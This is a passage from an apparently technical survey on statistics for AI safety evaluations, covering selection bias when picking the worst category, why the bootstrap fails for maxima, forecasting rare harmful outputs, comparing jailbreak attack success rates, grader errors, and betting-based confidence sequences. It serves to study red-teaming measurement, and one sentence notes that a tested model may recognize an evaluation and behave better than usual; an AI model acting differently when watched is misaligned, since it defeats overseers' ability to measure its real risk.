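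A nominal 95% lower bound is above the true rate whenever the pooled error exceeds 1.645. The largest of 20 independent standard normal variables has a mean of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 0.53. For $r=2$, this gives the pooled error a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.87, whereas the interval is calculated for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A normal variable with a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.87 exceeds 1.645, which is 0.65 standard deviations above its mean, about 26% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $r$.

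| Follow-up, as a multiple of the initial queries | Mean standardized error | Lower bound too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 7% |

The top row can be checked exactly. Without follow-up, the bound is right only if all 20 standardized errors are below 1.645, which has probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) gives the general result that coverage is $(1-\alpha)^m$ when $m$ groups tie for the maximum. For the other rows, the normal approximation is accurate because $W$ contributes most of the variation.

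These miss rates depend on $r$ and the number of tied categories, so a larger budget split in the same proportions doesn't reduce them. Reducing them to 6% would take a follow-up sample about 400 times the size of the initial one. The error is largest when categories are tied. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) reports that in clinical trials that continue only with the best-looking treatment, the bias likewise tends to be largest when all treatments are equally effective. If one category is clearly the worst, luck hardly affects which one is chosen, and the error disappears.

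The pooled estimate overstates the risk, so an upper bound on the chosen category's failure rate is conservative. With $r=2$, the bound falls below the true rate in only about 0.1% of evaluations. But the overestimate matters when a developer tries to fix the category and tests it again. If the developer chose the category on 100 queries and retests it with new prompts, the measured rate falls from about 15.6% to 10% on average, even if the fix did nothing.

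### Fresh follow-up data

Analyzing only the follow-up queries avoids the problem, because the choice of category doesn't distort the new answers. The follow-up error $W$ is therefore standard normal whichever category was chosen, and a 95% lower bound based on it is too high 5% of the time. If failures are rare, the exact Clopper–Pearson bounds apply to the follow-up sample too. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) describes the same solution for two-stage clinical trials, and a more efficient one that uses both stages and corrects for the selection.

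Discarding the initial data widens the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+r)/r}$. The increase is 22% for $r=2$ but only 2.5% for $r=20$, so pooling has little benefit after a large follow-up. The evaluator has to fix the size of the follow-up in advance and draw new prompts from the category, because resending the prompts that failed earlier would measure only the failure rate of those prompts. A fresh sample remains valid even if a person chose the category by intuition, a case that replay and weighting can't handle.

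An evaluator who can't send more queries could split the existing log, choosing the category with one half and estimating its failure rate with the other. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, show that splitting makes the choice less accurate. They instead add a small, controlled amount of randomness to the choice and correct for it exactly. In their simulation, this method chose nearly as well as using all the data, and an older method without the randomness gave intervals about six times as long. They also warn that some intervals for winners are valid only on average over all the categories that might have won. An interval from fresh data is valid for the specific category that won.

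Bootstrapping the pooled data doesn't help, because every resample keeps the same category. The evaluator could pick the highest category again in each resample, but the bootstrap would then treat the observed gaps between categories as real, which is also why replay fails at a tie. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a repair by Guo and He (2021), who shrink the gaps before each new choice. If $\hat p_{\max}$ is the highest observed rate, they raise the resampled rate of category $a$ by

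$$\left(1-n^{\,s-1/2}\right)(\hat p_{\max}-\hat p_a),$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $s$ is a setting between 0 and ½. With $n=2{,}000$ and $s=0.25$, about 15% of each gap remains. In large samples, gaps that are pure noise become negligible, while real gaps stay large compared with the noise. The result is a valid lower bound for the highest rate, but the method requires a list of categories fixed in advance, and its theory doesn't cover adaptive allocation.

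The category with the highest observed failure rate may also not have the highest true rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the true value of the chosen option from the best true value among all options. In a safety evaluation, a lower bound on the chosen category's failure rate is also a lower bound on the worst category's rate, which is at least as high. An upper bound for the chosen category, however, may be below the worst category's rate.

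A valid upper bound on the failure rate of the worst category in a fixed list is simple to compute, though. The evaluator computes an exact 95% upper bound for every category, using samples of planned size, and reports the highest. The worst category's bound covers its true failure rate at least 95% of the time, and the highest bound is at least as large, so no correction for testing 20 categories is necessary. However, the least-tested category can easily determine the reported bound, since even ten passes in ten queries leave an upper bound of 26%.

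### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

A claim about the worst rate over all prompts also covers prompts outside the log. Suppose, generously, that the evaluator has a random sample of $n$ prompts and knows each one's failure probability exactly. Each bootstrap draw misses the worst observed prompt with probability $1-1/n$, so a resample contains that prompt with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n \;\to\; 1-\frac1e \approx 63\%.$$

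The resampled maximum therefore equals the observed maximum about 63% of the time. If failure probabilities vary continuously across prompts, repeating the evaluation with new prompts would almost never produce the same maximum. In a paper on bootstrapping the median, Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025) use this mismatch to prove that the bootstrap is invalid for a maximum.

No resample can exceed the observed maximum either, so a percentile upper bound is always below the true worst rate in a continuous population. The basic interval does better but still fails. *moonboot* (2024) tests software for this problem on values spread uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit. If failure probabilities follow that distribution, the basic 95% upper bound in large samples is the observed maximum plus its distance from the third-highest value. The gaps between successive values near the limit behave like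 independent exponential variables with equal means, so the true limit lies above this bound a quarter of the time, however many prompts the evaluator tests.

One known fix is to draw only $m$ prompts per resample, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. For $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, about 1% of resamples contain the worst observed prompt. To convert the result to the full sample size, the evaluator must know or estimate how quickly the error of the maximum shrinks as the sample grows, which depends on how failure probabilities are distributed near the maximum.

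A weaker claim doesn't require that knowledge. Under the same assumptions, testing 1,000 random prompts gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the population is riskier than the worst prompt tested, by the same calculation as the $3/n$ rule. An adaptive search log doesn't support even this claim, because its prompts aren't a random sample. And with one answer per prompt, the highest observed failure rate is 100% as soon as any answer fails.

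### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to go beyond the observed maximum by extrapolating. They give each query a continuous score based on the probability $p$ that it produces the unwanted behavior, even if no sampled answer shows it. The score is $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, near the top, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a score often follows

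$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. On this line, $\ln p$ is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 above $10^{-4}$, the factor is two thirds. The forecast failure probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

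To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four models, they used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. The extrapolated forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

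*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any answer that a grader labels harmful, rather than of one specific answer. To estimate small probabilities, the researchers sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe and reweight the answers, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk on the rest, and the predictions closely matched the results. But the 7,725 requests were rewordings of only 309 originals, 25 for each, so a random split would usually put versions of the same request on both sides.

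Forecasting has been harder with real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Random noise usually pushes this kind of forecast upward, so Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such underestimates to the shape of the tail. The line may curve beyond the observed scores, or deployment may contain a rare, risky kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. No forecast based on common prompts can succeed if they carry little information about the rare ones.

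Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave adaptive attackers and uncertainty estimates to later work. A bootstrap could estimate part of the uncertainty. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves that the ordinary bootstrap, which fails for the raw maximum, works for some extrapolated quantities. But those estimates use more of the top observations as the sample grows, while the forecasts by Jones and colleagues use ten. Resampling also can't show whether the line bends beyond the data.

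### When attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators often compare models or attack methods by attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second had only one answer per request. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to a model 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one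 answer was counted as harmful. The other study reported a rate of 88% for its best attack method on the same model, although the graders were not identical.

Converting a single-answer failure rate into a best-of-50 rate requires knowing how risk varies across prompts. Suppose two models each have a single-answer failure rate of 1%. If the first model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, about 39% of prompts will produce at least one failure in 50 attempts. If the second always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, that share will still be only 1%.

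Grading errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a grader recognizes a share $s$ of true failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers, a true failure rate $\alpha$ appears on average as

$$s\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A bootstrap resamples the grades without correcting them, so with a large sample it puts a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

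Best-of-many success rates are especially vulnerable to false positives from the grader. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will report a success for about 39% of prompts after 50 safe answers each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell to near chance on answers produced by attacks. The sample contained only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, so it left out most of the easy refusals. However, wrongly flagged answers are the ones that raise an attack's reported success rate.

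A failure rate can also be a share of prompts or a share of responses. Kaur cites a model card from Anthropic, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for that share of prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, because the evaluation sampled five responses per prompt and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

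### What a search without failures shows

A search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have broken an unsafe model and spared a safe one. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model with unacceptable risk, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. By Kaur's formula, $n$ independent campaigns without a success multiply the odds that the risk is unacceptable by

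$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If a campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable models ($q_1$) and 10% of acceptable ones ($q_0$), one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 passes to do the same if unacceptable models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. A high attack success rate doesn't show that a search is informative, because the search may also break most acceptable models. If $q_0$ were 85%, one unsuccessful campaign would divide the odds by only 1.5, and five would provide slightly less evidence than one campaign with a $q_0$ of 10%.

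The evaluator can estimate $q_1$ by running the same search on a reference model known to have the dangerous behavior. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the search succeeds against them. The estimate may be too high for the model under test if that model recognizes the evaluation and behaves better than usual. Estimating $q_0$ is even harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

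Extending the result to deployment also assumes that the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries, on a measure based on shared words. Real attacks are a small part of ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks may still resemble them, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle this.

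## Early stopping, confidence sequences and Bayesian intervals

An evaluator can use the results to decide when to stop testing, as well as which prompts to test. Evaluators often test in batches, compute an interval after each one, and publish as soon as the interval supports a claim. This raises the error rate even if every prompt is drawn uniformly at random and nothing else about the evaluation is adaptive.

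### Checking a bootstrap bound after every batch

Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of prompts, and an evaluator wants to certify that the rate is below 10%. After each batch, the evaluator bootstraps all the data so far and issues a certificate if the 95% upper bound is below 10%. With large batches, a single check gives a wrong certificate 5% of the time. A second check after another batch of the same size is also wrong 5% of the time, and both are wrong in 2% of evaluations, so the chance of a wrong certificate rises to 5% + 5% − 2% = 8%. The normal approximation, which the bootstrap matches in large samples, gives these figures for more checks.

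| Equally spaced checks | Chance of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 21% |

With an unlimited budget, the chance rises to 100% because the error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can mislead, because the width of an interval for a failure rate depends on the estimated rate. If the first batch happens to contain no failures, the percentile interval has zero width, so an evaluator who wanted a width of at most ten percentage points stops there and reports a failure rate of zero.

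*CELEUS* simulated Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method that stops once its 95% interval is five points wide, and found that the final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Repeatedly checking the interval's width may not be the only cause, because Cer-Eval also uses the same data to group the questions and to compute the interval.

### Betting against a failure rate

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all contain the target at once with the stated probability:

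$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95.$$

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a 95% probability that all the intervals contain $\theta$ is equivalent to 95% coverage under every stopping rule. If all the intervals contain $\theta$, so does the one at which the evaluator stops. Conversely, one conceivable rule is to stop at the first interval that excludes $\theta$. Nobody could follow this rule without knowing $\theta$, but a guarantee for every rule has to include it.

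One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler for each candidate failure rate $m$. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model fails less often than $m$. Before each query, the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of their current wealth. A failure loses the stake, and a pass wins $m/(1-m)$ times the stake. These odds are fair if the true rate is $m$, and the gambler loses on average if it is higher. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test supermartingale because it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is never expected to rise if the true rate is $m$.

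Expected wealth therefore never exceeds $1, no matter when the gambler stops. A gambler who stops on reaching $20 has at most a 1/20 chance of getting there, since a higher chance would make the expected wealth more than $1. This bound is Ville's inequality. The evaluator rejects a rate $m$ once the gambler for that rate has $20, and the upper bound at any moment is the highest rate not yet rejected. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected.

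If the candidate failure rate is $m = 10\%$ and the stake is half the wealth, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.056, so 56 passes in a row reject the candidate. A failure halves the wealth, which takes 13 more passes to recover. Staking everything would reject 10% after 29 passes, the same number as the exact binomial bound, but a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero. If the true failure rate is 2%, the best stake is 80% of the wealth, and rejection takes about 60 queries on average.

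An evaluator doesn't know the true rate, so practical methods set each stake from earlier outcomes. A badly chosen stake delays rejection, but the bound stays valid as long as the stake doesn't depend on the outcome being bet on. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a valid process wrongly rejected a fair coin in 4.2% of runs of up to 500 tosses, compared with 22.5% for a naive ratio fitted to the same data.

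### When earlier results choose the prompts

The game stays fair under adaptive allocation. Suppose each category has its own gamblers, who bet only when the rule tests that category. Whatever the history, the next prompt from category $a$ still fails with probability $p_a$, so the bounds hold under explore-then-commit and upper-confidence-bound rules, even when categories tie and nobody can calculate the selection probabilities. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses confidence sequences of this kind for each arm, and lets both the choice of arm and the decision to ask for a human audit depend on the full history.

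The bounds can be wide for a category that the rule dropped early. After ten passes and no failures, staking half the wealth each time gives an upper bound of 41% on the failure rate, compared with 26% from the exact bound for a fixed plan. For an average over several categories, the evaluator can combine bounds at a stricter level, as with the replay method.

If the rule records its selection probabilities, the gamblers can bet directly on the weighted terms $\phi_t$ from the earlier section. Each query then multiplies the wealth against $m$ by

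$$1+\lambda_t(\phi_t-m),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet. Every $\phi_t$ has expected value $\theta$ given the history, so this factor has expected value 1 when $m=\theta$. Unlike the normal interval for the same terms, the result doesn't require the conditional variance to settle or the sample to be large. The cost is that large weights force small bets, because the wealth must not become negative.

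### Sequential methods for language models

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar apply this idea to a new model's average accuracy on a fixed benchmark. Like Factorized Active Querying, their method predicts each answer from earlier models' results. Their querying rule focuses on the two ends of the current interval, since the interval narrows only when a candidate at one end is rejected. The rule calculates how fast the log wealth against each endpoint should grow under each possible set of selection probabilities, then uses the set that maximizes the slower of the two rates.

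The guarantee holds at any stopping time and for any querying rule that gives every question a positive probability, even if the predictions are wrong. But it applies to the exact set of surviving candidates, and the software checks only a grid of a few hundred values. Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut is not valid in general. The true value could lie between the last surviving candidate and the next value on the grid.

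Their querying rule often failed to beat uniform sampling. In simulations with 500 questions, no rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling combined with betting was competitive in all five settings that used predictions. Betting did much worse with the specialized rule than with uniform sampling, even when the rule was given every question's true success probability, because small selection probabilities forced small bets. An alternative to betting based on likelihood ratios was less sensitive to small selection probabilities but more sensitive to wrong predictions. The coverage checks used at most 50 runs per setting, too few to detect a modest shortfall in coverage.

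*CELEUS* reports clearer savings. It uses the estimator described in the section on weighting for sampling without replacement, with predictions from a smaller language model. It is more likely to choose questions whose predictions are uncertain, but every remaining question keeps at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, so no correction gets more than 2.5 times the weight it would have there. The table gives the median number of graded answers needed for a 95% interval five points wide.

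| Benchmark | Standard betting, uniform sampling | *CELEUS* without predictions, uniform sampling | Full *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needs 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than standard betting, but 62% to 82% of that saving remains without predictions or adaptive selection. The selection rule uses the tested model's answers to the entire question bank, so the method reduces grading but not queries to the model.

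A fixed plan would need even fewer questions. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, so 1,537 random questions are always enough for a normal interval five points wide. *CELEUS* needed more than twice as many on every benchmark. Some of the extra questions allow cautiously for generalizing beyond the bank, and many of the others keep the interval valid whenever the evaluator stops. An evaluator who only wants a certain width doesn't need that flexibility and should fix the sample size in advance.

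Early stopping is more valuable when the evaluator has a decision to make and some cases are easy. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, look for the best five of 15 models. Their method stops querying a model once its position is clear and resumes if the position becomes uncertain again. It compares models on the same question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. It can return a wrong answer only if it rejects the true set, so it needs no correction for the 3,003 possible sets of five. It used 35.5% to 38.4% fewer model queries than an earlier sequential method, and 45.6% to 68.4% fewer when the task was only to decide whether one given model belonged in the top five.

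### The price in width

Suppose 1,200 uniformly drawn prompts produce 120 failures. The table compares three 95% intervals. The betting interval allows bets in both directions and uses earlier outcomes to set each stake, starting from a flat prior. The simple confidence sequence uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the outcomes, and divides the 5% error probability among all possible stopping times.

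| Method | Interval | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.3% to 11.7% | No |
| Betting | 7.1% to 13.5% | Yes |
| Hoeffding sequence | 1.3% to 18.7% | Yes |

The betting interval is nearly twice as wide as the normal one, and the Hoeffding sequence is about five times as wide.

Betting's advantage is larger when outcomes hardly vary. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested explanations of how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences. The explanations scored between 0.96 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.005 with betting. In the paper's experiments, betting typically reduced the number of tests needed for a certificate by a factor of 10 to 30. Directing tests at suspected weak points didn't always help, and for one image classifier it raised the number needed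 from 64 to 131.

Adaptive selection can make a crude bound useless. The margin of ±157 percentage points that Wu and colleagues calculated for 1,200 queries comes from the size of the weights. Their rule guarantees each question only 5% of its uniform probability, which means that a surprising answer can move a term $\phi_t$ by up to 20 in either direction. For terms with a range of 40, Hoeffding's inequality gives

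$$40\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 1200}} \approx 1.57.$$

This is for a fixed sample size, and a confidence sequence of the same kind would be wider.

Betting does far better because it uses the values that actually occur. Record failures as 1, and suppose that the predictions are so good that all 1,200 terms equal the estimate. A term could still have jumped by 20, so a bet against a high failure rate can't be larger than about 1/20. Against a rate five points above the estimate, the wealth is then

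$$\left(1+\frac{0.05}{20}\right)^{1200} \approx 20,$$

which puts the upper bound five points above the estimate.

No valid method can reduce that five-point margin by much. If 5% of the bank consisted of failures that the predictions had missed, each query would have a 0.25% chance of finding one, and 1,200 queries would miss them all 5% of the time. If the method had a fifth of the variance of uniform sampling at 50% accuracy, the normal upper bound would be only about one point above the estimate, but the variance estimate behind it leaves out any failures the evaluation hasn't found. Guaranteeing each question half its uniform probability would reduce the five-point margin to half a point, but would remove most of the freedom to concentrate on informative questions.

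### A posterior for every prompt

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution for each prompt's pass rate and updates it after every answer. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues use Beta priors. After $r$ passes in $n$ runs, a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ prior becomes

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha+r,\;\beta+n-r).$$

Random draws from all the posteriors give a distribution for any summary of the pass rates, such as the average, the lowest, or the number of prompts above a threshold. On 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, an AI agent passed 17 in a single run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six.

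Their greedy rule is designed to reduce the variance of that number. If $\gamma_i$ is the posterior probability that prompt $i$ is below the threshold, the variance is $\sum_i \gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)$. The rule calculates the expected reduction in this sum from one more answer to each prompt, and tests the prompt with the largest expected reduction. The table shows this calculation for four prompts, with a flat prior and a 90% threshold.

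| Results so far | Probability that the pass rate is above 90% | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 passes | 47% | 0.017 |
| None | 10% | 0.008 |
| 20 passes | 89% | 0.003 |
| 3 passes, 3 failures | 0.3% | Almost 0 |

The rule would test the prompt that already had five passes before the untested one, which helps explain why some JailbreakBench prompts got their first test so late.

On GAIA and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the greedy rule needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than cycling through the prompts. On MT-Bench, where a grader compares two models' replies, it needed less than half as many. It saved no answers on JailbreakBench when the threshold was 95%, because the model refused nearly all requests almost every time. It saved 54% to 84% of the answers there when the threshold was 80% or lower.

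These savings describe how quickly the estimate approaches the posterior from all the stored answers, not how quickly it approaches the truth. Measured against that posterior, cycling had 3.4 times the greedy rule's error on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld at ten answers per prompt. Measured against a plain count from the stored answers, without a prior, the ratios were only 1.11 and 1.02. The plain count is also noisy with 20 answers per prompt, so the greedy rule's real advantage on these two benchmarks is uncertain.

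With few answers per prompt, the prior can determine the result. Kher and colleagues tried five symmetric priors, from the flat Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. On JailbreakBench, at an average of two answers per prompt, the choice of prior changed the error in the estimated number of reliably refused requests by about 70 out of 100 under the greedy rule and 65 under cycling. For example, if the model has refused a request in both of two attempts, the probability that it refuses that request more than 95% of the time is 14% under the flat prior and 82% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). At five answers per prompt, the effect on JailbreakBench was still about 70 requests under the greedy rule. On GAIA, the effect under the greedy rule had fallen to 2.6 questions out of 27, slightly less than under cycling.

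### Why the allocation rule cancels, and what that leaves open

The probability of the recorded data under an adaptive rule is

$$\prod_t P(A_t\mid H_{t-1})\;\times\;\prod_t p_{A_t}^{Y_t}(1-p_{A_t})^{1-Y_t}.$$

The first product describes how the rule chose the arms. It depends on the history but not on the unknown failure rates, so it cancels when we use Bayes' rule to compare two sets of rates. A decision to stop cancels in the same way, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls the Stopping Rule Principle. The product doesn't cancel if a tester chooses prompts using private knowledge of where the model is weak, because the choice is then evidence about the failure rates.

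*Knowing When to Stop* also warns that adaptive item selection or changes in the model during testing may compromise stopping decisions. This can happen, for example, when the evaluator fits a single failure rate to all the prompts while the selection rule oversamples risky ones. The posterior then describes the pooled rate, with the same distortion as before.

A separate posterior for each prompt avoids that mistake but still depends on the prior. In the earlier example, the evaluator runs each prompt in a bank of 1,000 twice, then eight more times if the two results disagree. A Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior for each failure rate has a mean of 10% and assumes that most prompts almost never fail while a few nearly always do. The table shows the expected posterior mean under this prior for two banks with a true average failure rate of 10%.

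| True failure rates | Two runs of every prompt | Extra runs after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vary as the prior assumes | 10% | 10% |
| 10% for every prompt | 10% | 6.5% |

The adaptive rule does no harm if the prior is right. But if the prior has the right mean and the wrong spread, only the fixed plan still gives the right average. A typical 95% interval from the adaptive plan would be 5.9% to 7.1%. The allocation rule still cancels from Bayes' rule, but its choices determine how much the error in the prior matters.

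With a correct prior, a Bayesian interval guarantees an error rate averaged over models, while coverage applies to each model separately. Suppose an evaluator issues a certificate when the posterior probability of a failure rate above 10% is at most 5%. If true rates are distributed across models as the prior assumes, at most 5% of certificates are wrong, however often the evaluator checks. But for a model with a rate just above 10%, checking after each of ten large batches produces a wrong certificate about 17% of the time, because the posterior bound is close to the ordinary confidence bound. The overall share of wrong certificates stays within 5% because it also counts the correct certificates issued to models with lower rates.

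Simulation can show how a posterior performs in particular cases. When Kher and colleagues extended their method to graders' ratings on a scale, their 90% intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of runs. To get coverage at every fixed failure rate, the evaluator can instead use the prior to set the stakes in the betting interval described above. A poor prior then widens the interval, but the coverage still holds.
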